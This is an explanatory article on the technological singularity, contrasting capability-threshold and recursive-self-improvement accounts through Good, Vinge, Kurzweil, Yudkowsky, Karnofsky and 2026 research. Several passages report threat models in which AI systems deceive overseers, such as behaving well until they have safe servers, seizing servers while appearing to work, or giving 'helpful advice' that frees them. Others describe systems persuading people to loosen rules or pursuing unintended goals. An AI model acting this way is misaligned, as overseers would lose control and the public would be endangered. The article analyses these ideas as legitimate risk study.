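# The singularity as a feedback loop and as a capability threshold

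## Two meanings of the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world so quickly or so deeply that people can no longer foresee or control what happens. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, when a few mathematicians began to ask what would follow if machines became better than people at intellectual work. It has since spread through science fiction, philosophy and the technology business, but there is still no test that would show whether the singularity has happened. The term is loose enough that Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, could declare in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026) and in December place humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity'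 Is near*, 2026).

The word "singularity" is used loosely, in large part because it can mean either a level of ability that machines might reach or a process by which they might improve. Both ideas appear in a passage from 1965, one directly after the other.

### Good's passage

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition sets a level of capability relative to people, regardless of who built the machine or how long the work took. In the next sentence, he described a process. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

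The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the inference in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that a machine more intelligent than any human will also be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a more intelligent machine than any that humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same is true of each successor, provided that each machine does what it is capable of doing.

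The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, which Chalmers grants for simplicity. It doesn't specify the size or timing of the steps, so each machine could improve on the last by less and take longer to arrive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore dispute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because one may not occur if new ideas become harder to find or some input to research becomes a bottleneck. Their objection doesn't affect the definition of the capability threshold, since a machine could surpass every living person even if its successors arrived slowly.

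In Good's version, reaching the level sets off the process, and others had similar ideas before him. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes a 1949 lecture by the mathematician John von Neumann on automata that build other automata. Von Neumann thought such machines could only produce things simpler than themselves until they passed a "critical size", above which the process could "become explosive". Alan Turing, in 1951, was more interested in how machines would eventually compare with people. He expected them to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control.

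Good worried both about failing to build an ultraintelligent machine and about controlling one. His abstract opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. By 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser also quotes, Good was explaining why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend who its operators should be, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots. For this to happen, the machine only has to be cleverer than the people in charge of it, and it doesn't have to improve itself.

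### Vinge, Kurzweil and the three schools

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea in a 1983 magazine article and gave its best-known statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). That paper treats the singularity as a capability threshold. It argues that the change would come from creating "entities with greater than human intelligence" and describes four ways to do so: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Beyond the threshold, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Science-fiction writers had already encountered this problem, since their most careful extrapolations now ended in something unknowable.

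Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs at very high speed, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs in kind. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future, but even the weak kind worried him, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free.

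Vinge's essay also describes a feedback loop. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". In one passage he calls superhumanity the essence of the singularity and distinguishes his view from von Neumann's. Von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" but seemed to have only ordinary technological progress in mind. In another passage Vinge calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence. Readers have drawn both meanings from the essay.

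In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a coming era in which technology changes so fast, and with such far-reaching effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology helps to produce the next, so progress is exponential. He argued that people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will badly underestimate this progress. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. On that estimate, the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first would bring about twenty thousand. According to LessWrong, a discussion site where many of these arguments took place, he dated the singularity to 2045. He expected people to merge with their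 machines rather than lose to them.

Kurzweil's evidence includes charts of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily. To address the suspicion that he had picked events to fit the pattern, he combined fifteen lists, most of them by other people. This only partly helps, because everyone who compiles such a list knows the recent past best and is likely to list more milestones from it, so the lists can agree and still share the same bias. Kurzweil describes an acceleration of technology as a whole, in which AI doing AI research has no special role until late, though he did expect a further speed-up once technology "takes full control of its own progression" (Edge, *What's Your Law?*, 2004).

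By 2007 these ideas had become so mixed together that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained of "Singularity paste". In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he separated three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

- **Accelerating change**, the school of Kurzweil. Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, from which one can predict with fair precision when new technologies, AI among them, will arrive.
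- **The event horizon**, the school of Vinge. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once technology improves on human intelligence the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could say what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as intelligent. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, one has to play at its level.
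- **The intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

Yudkowsky points out that the schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The event-horizon school must object that nobody can predict what such minds will do. The intelligence-explosion school must object that the forecast is too slow, because by then research would move at the speed of transistors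 instead of neurons. These two schools' strong claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, though Yudkowsky does not say why. Anyone who predicts that superhuman minds will race towards the physical limits is already predicting a good deal about minds that the event-horizon school considers unpredictable.

Yudkowsky's division is useful, but it sorts the writers too neatly. Vinge described a runaway process as well as a horizon, and Good's explosion begins with a machine that has passed human level. Those who accepted the explosion still disagreed about it, and Yudkowsky later argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how sudden and how local it would be.

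The mathematical meaning is narrower than any of these. A singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, as when 1/x grows without limit while x shrinks towards zero. A model of growth has a finite-time singularity if the quantity it describes becomes infinite at a definite date. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff calculated a runaway of this kind in 1985, but few people take the infinity literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field does, and he treats the date as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then. Kurzweil likewise wrote that growth rates would stay finite, though growth would look vertical to unenhanced humans.

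### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do intellectual work in general, rather than just one task, about as well as a human. Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability across most intellectual work. Chalmers distinguishes three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Others set a lower threshold or use a different comparison, such as the best experts in each field or a large organisation. The choice matters because a system could outperform every individual scientist and still achieve less than an institute that employs thousands of them.

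Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the research that produces more capable AI, with or without humans in the process. Ord uses the term in this wide sense, which includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says of this stage, "We are not there yet". On the wide definition, recursive self-improvement was under way by 2026, since the article reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. People who agree on the facts about AI research can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

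An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by recursive self-improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it as the compression of years of advances into months or less. In his reply to critics, Chalmers defines a singularity, or intelligence explosion, more strictly, as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for the mathematical case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If AI made five years of progress in six months but stopped short of superintelligence, that would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by the other two.

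### Two accounts of the danger

In the threshold account, the danger begins when an AI system passes some level of ability relative to humans. In the feedback-loop account, the danger is AI improving AI at an increasing pace, however capable it already is.

| | Threshold account | Feedback-loop account |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim is about | How capable an AI system is | How fast AI progress speeds up because AI contributes to it |
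| What would count as its having happened | A system outperforms people across most intellectual work, however slowly it got there | AI-driven research keeps shortening the time to the next advance, until years of progress arrive in months |
| What AI is compared with | Humans: a single person, the best experts or a large organisation | Its own earlier rate of progress, and the speed at which people and institutions can respond |
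| What people fear | Nobody can predict, contain or correct a system that out-thinks everyone | Oversight, safety research and law fall behind before anyone can learn from mistakes |

The two accounts are compatible, and Good's passage combines them, but neither implies the other. Human researchers might build a superintelligence by ordinary means, without any runaway self-improvement beforehand. A feedback loop might also begin to amplify itself while AI is still worse than people at much of their work. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-amplification begins when the research system crosses a stability boundary, which does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

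People often hold both fears at once. Chan and colleagues include both in their list of what an intelligence explosion might do. Capabilities could grow faster than society can keep up with, which is a fear about pace, and humanity could lose control over superhuman systems, which is a fear about level. Faster growth would bring that level sooner.

During 2026, public discussion shifted somewhat from the level of AI capability to the process of self-improvement. The title of a DeepLearning.AI article, *RSI Is the New AGI*, reflects this shift (RSI is the common abbreviation for recursive self-improvement). In the business press, Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that Silicon Valley leaders were using "singularity" for a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up.

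People who discuss the loop can still disagree about the level. In October 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer took part in a working group at an event organised by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. Its task was to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. The group also had to ask whether a process counted as recursive self-improvement if humans still supplied the hardware or approved each step. Conitzer thinks the deeper problem was that members imagined different results. Some had in mind a much stronger version of existing AI, still largely confined to computers. Others pictured AI that runs factories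 and robots but reasons in terms people can follow, or AI that understands the world in a way humans cannot follow at all.

Altman raised both concerns in December 2026. He wanted governments to cap the intelligence of AI models, relative to that of people, at a point where humans could still follow events and foresee what was coming. Sanders reports that Altman also said recursive self-improvement would need limits on "how fast and how far" it may go.

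## The threshold account: a machine that outsmarts people

The threshold account describes a contest between an AI system and the people responsible for it. The argument runs as follows.

1. The system becomes better than its overseers at making plans, persuading people and finding technical weaknesses, such as flaws in the software that confines it.
2. The overseers can then no longer judge its work or foresee its moves. When it proposes a plan, they can't tell whether the plan is good or only looks good to them.
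3. The system's aims differ from theirs.
4. It has some way to act on the world, such as an internet connection, money or people who follow its advice.
5. Where the aims conflict, the system gets its way.

Superhuman ability gives the system its advantage and, in most versions of the argument, lets it win, but its aims and access have other causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece. Training rewards behaviour, so a system can behave well throughout training and still end up pursuing something its developers never intended. This can happen at any level of ability, but if the system is mediocre, its developers can notice the problem and retrain it.

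People give AI access to their email, code and bank accounts because it is useful there. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, however careful everyone else is. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that this use mostly bypassed their employers.

Overseers can also lose track of a system that is no smarter than they are if it produces more than they can read or hides something in its work. Many employees defraud employers who are just as intelligent as they are. If the system were more capable than its overseers, such failures would be normal instead of occasional.

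The last step, from greater ability to victory, is the hardest to establish. Yudkowsky's earlier chess example showed that a weaker player can't predict a stronger player's moves, and he and Soares add that the weaker player can still predict who will win. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a grandmaster who gives away enough of them will lose to an amateur. People would start with a large advantage over an AI system because they control the computers, factories and armies. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. The argument is stronger for lesser outcomes, such as a company losing control of a system it runs.

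### Whom the machine has to beat

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass any one person, however clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares AI with the best human minds in practically every field, and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses nearly the same standard. Read strictly, Good's and Bostrom's definitions hardly differ, because a machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities must beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation. Both definitions require it to beat only one human at a time.

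Researchers at Google DeepMind set a much higher bar in June 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large organisations on virtually all tasks. The paper's example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper fixes the technology at an early date because better tools increase what people can do, and people with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then have it do the task. A system that only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would fall somewhere between the paper's AGI and its ASI.

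The choice of yardstick can change the date of crossing by years. Suppose a developer builds a system in 2030 that is slightly better than the best human expert in nearly every field. Running one copy for a year costs $10 million, and the developer can spend $1 billion a year. By Bostrom's yardstick, the system is at or near superintelligence in 2030. But the developer can afford only 100 copies, enough for a superb institute but far too few for a whole research field. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the same budget pays for 25,600 copies in 2034, about as many as the experts in the DeepMind illustration. Doing ten years of their work in one year would take roughly ten times as many copies, which the developer could afford by 2036. These dates assume that the copies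 divide up the work as well as human experts do. If they all make the same mistakes, the crossing comes later.

In this example the copies become cheaper and more numerous after 2030, but no individual copy becomes cleverer. The people who check a copy's work would already struggle in 2030, because a reviewer or a small team can't draw on the knowledge of an entire field. Governments and large companies might remain more capable than the AI for several more years. The individual yardstick is therefore better for judging when oversight fails, and the organisational one for judging when AI could win an open conflict.

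### Reaching the threshold without a loop

Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning, wherever it is possible to do much better than people. They conclude that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, everyone will die, and they want governments to prohibit it. The conclusion applies even if human researchers get there with those methods through decades of ordinary work. Yudkowsky had earlier put himself in the intelligence-explosion school, but their book's central argument doesn't depend on a runaway feedback loop.

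Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI. Developers could scale up existing kinds of system, discover a new approach, combine many AI agents into a collective, or use AI to improve AI. Several of these could happen at once. AI might well help with all four, but only the last depends on a feedback loop.

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lowered the requirement further by arguing that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none were much more capable than a person, because there could be so many of them. He considered only whether they could succeed, not why they would want to attack.

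His figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI. Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a developer trains a system that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

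The developer could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year with as much computing power as it used for training. Karnofsky correctly puts the number at "several hundred million". He compares it with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion and with the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies would equal 6 per cent of that population and outnumber those personnel by more than a hundred to one. Both comparisons are accurate, but they understate the workforce, because a copy that runs day and night works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

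The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With Cotra's figure and the same amount of training, the number of copies falls to 32 million. He also assumes that training uses about ten times the computing power that would be available by 2036 under Cotra's central estimate. If the training figure were ten times lower as well, there would be about 3 million copies, not many more than the number of people in the US armed forces. Karnofsky replies that using Cotra's central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, though the system would arrive later. His conclusion depends on training taking far more computing power than running, and this may change. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced AI might need much more computing power to run.

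Readers also objected that a developer who had spent its whole budget on training might have no money left to run copies. Karnofsky answered that investors who had paid for a speculative project would pay at least as much again once it worked, and that falling prices would soon let others afford the same computing power.

The post *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether the economy could absorb hundreds of millions of new workers in about a year, or use them widely outside certain sectors. It still treats a takeover as plausible because the argument doesn't depend on such large numbers. This seems right for some kinds of attack. A few thousand copies of an AI skilled at hacking could do great damage, but occupying territory or running an economy would take far more.

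A more serious doubt is whether the copies would act together, since large human populations rarely unite behind one plan. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear answer, but he thinks it reasonably likely that systems trained in very similar ways would share many goals, or at least cooperate more easily with one another than with people. This is most likely for copies of one model. If rival companies trained the systems for different purposes, one side could have far fewer systems than the total.

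People could also try to switch the computers off, but Karnofsky expects the systems to behave well until they have somewhere safe to run. They might recruit human allies to rent property and servers, or take over a company's servers while appearing to still do their jobs. This would require deception and patience, which people also have, and would work if security were no better than what human hackers already defeat. He mentions that AI research on efficiency could multiply the copies further, which would be a feedback loop, but the first few hundred million copies need only the computing power already used for training.

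### Uneven abilities

If AI becomes superhuman at some tasks long before others, there may be no single point at which it becomes smarter than people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI's recent successes with its failures on questions that most people find easy. The successes it cites include a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. One of the easy questions shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

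The test has 136 tasks, each in four versions, for a total of 544 questions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when Kelly and colleagues required a model to get all four versions of a task right four times each. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily.

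The scores don't mean that people are better overall, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three of four people had got right. Even on these, individual people were right only 90.8 per cent of the time, and nobody asked them to repeat their answers. If each attempt had an independent 90.8 per cent chance of being right, a person would get sixteen in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. Real people would do better on questions they understand, but perfect consistency is hard for anyone.

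People and models differed in which tasks they found harder. On the wider set of candidate questions, people did best on vision, at 84 per cent, and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, at 76 per cent. On the questions in the final test, the models scored 98 per cent on mathematics and procedures and 83 per cent on vision. An average over all tasks would hide this difference, and whether people or models scored higher would depend on how many questions of each kind the test included.

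The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same point as a matter of principle in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence is poorly defined, especially between species, and can't be measured on a one-dimensional scale. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The AI Futures Project answers with a comparison to size. Length and weight give different answers about whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but it still makes sense to call a jumbo jet larger than a person. Likewise, if AI were far ahead of people on every measure, the choice of measure wouldn't matter.

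That is a good reply for the distant case. The models of late 2026 were still closer to the snake, ahead of people on some measures and behind them on others.

However, the outsmarting argument does not need an overall ranking, because it depends on only a few abilities. A system that miscounts the mugs in a photograph might still persuade an engineer to give it a password. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since existing models already are. If those tasks include planning, persuasion and hacking, the system would become dangerous before it met any broad definition of superintelligence, and outperforming people at "virtually all tasks" would be the wrong threshold to wait for.

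Unreliability would make a hostile plan harder to carry out. A system that succeeds at each step 98 per cent of the time has only a 13 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps in a row, and a mistake could alert its overseers. A good planner would notice and repair many of its errors, so its chance of completing the plan would be higher than that. Overseers should still care about a system's worst performance as well as its best.

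### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would apply even if AI were superhuman at everything. They argue that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to split intelligence into capability and power, so that a gain in one doesn't automatically count as a gain in the other. There is some historical support for this distinction, since people lived for hundreds of thousands of years with little more power than chimpanzees, and most of the increase since then came from accumulated tools, knowledge and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, comparable to electricity, and expect it to add to the power of the people and organisations that use it.

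In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, and should. A better-designed system would still need permission to run a hospital, and new drugs would still have to be tested on patients. They also think people can control AI without first making sure that it shares their aims. Their methods include auditing systems before use, monitoring them in operation, and limiting each one to the access it needs. They say this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

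The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable, but thinks they suit systems close to human level. It compares them to ordinary computer security. A strong password and caution with suspicious emails will stop most criminals, but not a determined national intelligence service. Agencies that face such an opponent also have to worry about whether their own staff are loyal, just as overseers of an AI have to worry about whether it shares their aims.

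Much of this dispute depends on how persuasive AI systems could become. Laws and access rules are outside an AI system, but people maintain them, and a system that could reliably persuade those people could get the rules loosened. The AI Futures Project expects developers to use superintelligence this way, to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. If AI systems can't become much more persuasive than skilled humans, these external limits are much more secure.

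Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human limitations are less of a handicap in most real-world tasks than in chess, where a computer gains a decisive advantage from sheer calculation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about forecasting is easier to test, because forecasts can be checked against what happens.

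By late 2026 AI had matched or nearly matched the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, well within the range of chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In individual rankings, four of the ten professionals still beat every program.

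The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI models with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The Metaculus contest doesn't have this weakness, because people and programs competed in the same season.

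These results fit both sides' expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans, and so far it hasn't. But the gap closed quickly, and AI would also pass through a tie on the way to a large lead. If the programs remain level with the professionals for several more years while AI improves elsewhere, the case for a ceiling will be much stronger.

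The AI Futures Project sees no reason for such a ceiling to lie at the human level. It argues that professional pundits might have looked like the limit in 1980, until researchers found superforecasters and then better ways to combine their judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this history supports them. They say that human ability isn't fixed by biology and that people will use better tools, including AI, to improve their forecasts. The disagreement is partly about which tools people may use when they are compared with AI. Genewein and colleagues limit them to the technology of 2010, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor let the technology improve. AI could therefore meet the DeepMind standard while people using AI still matched AI working alone.

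Forecasting elections is also only a small part of what a hostile system would need to do. A tie at forecasting is weak evidence of how well AI can find flaws in software, where a program can test millions of possibilities and immediately detect which ones work. It also does not settle how persuasive AI can become.

Karnofsky's argument avoids much of the objection because it already separates power from intelligence. His AI systems get their power from numbers, money, and the servers and machines that people let them run. The question is then how much control people will hand over and how closely they will watch the systems that have it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. With Karnofsky's 317 million copies, there would be about sixteen working-age people per copy. If the cost of a copy then fell fourfold a year and spending stayed the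 same, there would be one person per copy after two years. After that, people would have to leave much of the watching to other AI systems, and would need some reason to trust those systems.

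## How AI that builds better AI forms a feedback loop

Karnofsky counted copies of an AI system to show that they could win a conflict with people, but in the feedback-loop account, the copies matter because they can do AI research.

### One trip round the loop

The loop begins with ordinary work inside an AI company. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides AI research between scientists and engineers. Scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Engineers write the code for the experiments, fix bugs, make programs run faster and collect data. AI has helped most with engineering. One successful researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, a model could do in 30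 minutes what would have taken him hours.

Some of this work produces better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power. By one measure Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

AI can also help improve training material. Much of this material now consists of simulated workplaces in which a model practises a task and receives a score. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout. A data company hires an expert in such deals to supply the documents, spreadsheets and success criteria. AI developers buy these environments by the thousand. AI agents can now speed up parts of the work of making them, including the interview with the expert. An employee of an AI company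 said at the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone. Developers also use language models to filter training data and grade answers, which once required human judgement.

The developer then trains a successor, tests it and gives it to its own researchers, often before the public can use it. For example, in its February 2026 release announcement for GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), OpenAI said that its coding system Codex was speeding up the research used to improve Codex. Many of OpenAI's researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months earlier.

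AI that builds better AI forms a feedback loop only if the successor is better at AI research. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the AI agent that does a task from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes to the agent. An agent may get better at its tasks with every round while the improver stays the same. If a new model writes better letters to customers but is no better at designing experiments, the next model will take just as long to develop. The paper reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases in which the improver also gets better.

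### A workforce that produces its own recruits

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which expand it again.

To estimate how large the workforce could be, they start with the computing power that OpenAI uses to run its models. It can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, where a token is the short piece of text that a language model produces at each step. They take 500,000 tokens as the equivalent of one researcher's working day, because models produced about that many in a test of AI research tasks with runs of up to eight hours:

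10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers.

Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by a factor of about ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave nothing for customers. And producing a given number of tokens in a day doesn't mean a model has done a day's worth of expert work. But even if an expert-level system needed a hundred times as many tokens, and OpenAI could spare only a tenth of its capacity, the company would still have the equivalent of 20,000 researchers. That figure is closer to the forecast in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part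 I)* (2026) that each leading developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

Chan and colleagues point out that AI would probably progress much more slowly if there were ten times fewer human researchers, or if they worked ten times more slowly. This shows that research labour matters, but it's weaker evidence that adding so many researchers would speed up progress much. A company that lost most of its researchers would drop its least promising projects first, but if it had ten times as many, it would have to give some of them projects it had previously thought not worth doing.

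Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI did all the research, the workforce would also grow a hundredfold within months or years, even if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold increase would take between about eight months and two years. It would take longer with better software alone, because some of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware.

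Cunningham and colleagues note that almost any technology qualifies as recursively self-improving if the term only means that a technology contributes to its own improvement. Engineers have long used computers to design the chips for faster computers. But a faster computer only shortens the calculations; engineers still have to decide what to build, and the computer doesn't increase the number of engineers.

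AI might differ because it can also replace the engineers. The larger its share of the work, the more each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose a new model works twice as fast as the old one. If AI accounts for 20 per cent of a research project's time, the project finishes 10 per cent sooner. At 90 per cent it finishes 45 per cent sooner, and if AI does everything, the project takes half the time. Some people at the workshop saw AI as a more ordinary research tool, comparable to a spreadsheet or a modern programming language. They will be right if AI's share of the work stops growing well before it reaches 100 per cent.

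### Software, chips and factories

Most discussion of the loop is about software, but AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three loops by the kind of work AI takes over.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | About three months to train a new model, and less to fine-tune an existing one |
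| Chip technology | Research and design at semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring a new technology into factories and produce a stock of chips |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build new factories |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first. The work is entirely digital, and AI developers can record their own staff doing it and train AI on the recordings. Chip design would come next. It is also mostly thinking, but much of the knowledge belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on through apprenticeships. The tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea may require a physical experiment. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

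The delays suggest the same order. Even if AI took over software research and chip design on the same day, developers could train several new models before the first AI-designed chips arrived. The later loops would add to the software loop rather than replace it.

They could also matter if the software loop turned out to be weak. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves rapidly for a while and then slows down, and further progress depends on better chips and more factories. In another, neither software nor chip design is enough to make progress accelerate, so AI improves at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 until robots are building chip factories, and progress becomes extremely fast only later.

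The loops also differ in who has to take part. One company can run the software loop on chips it already has, which is one reason Chan and colleagues focus on it. The chip-technology loop would probably involve companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Forethought expects countries with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation, such as China and the Gulf states, to play a larger part in the chip-production loop.

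### What slows the loop

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues think it might, but they identify four frictions that would work against such a takeoff.

**Diminishing returns.** Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If it is already 50 per cent efficient, research can at most double its efficiency. Large workforces also waste effort, because people duplicate one another's work and some problems are hard to divide up.

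As the problems get harder, the loop can compensate by supplying more researchers. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. Better researchers could also help, because one genius may find an idea that any number of mediocre ones would miss.

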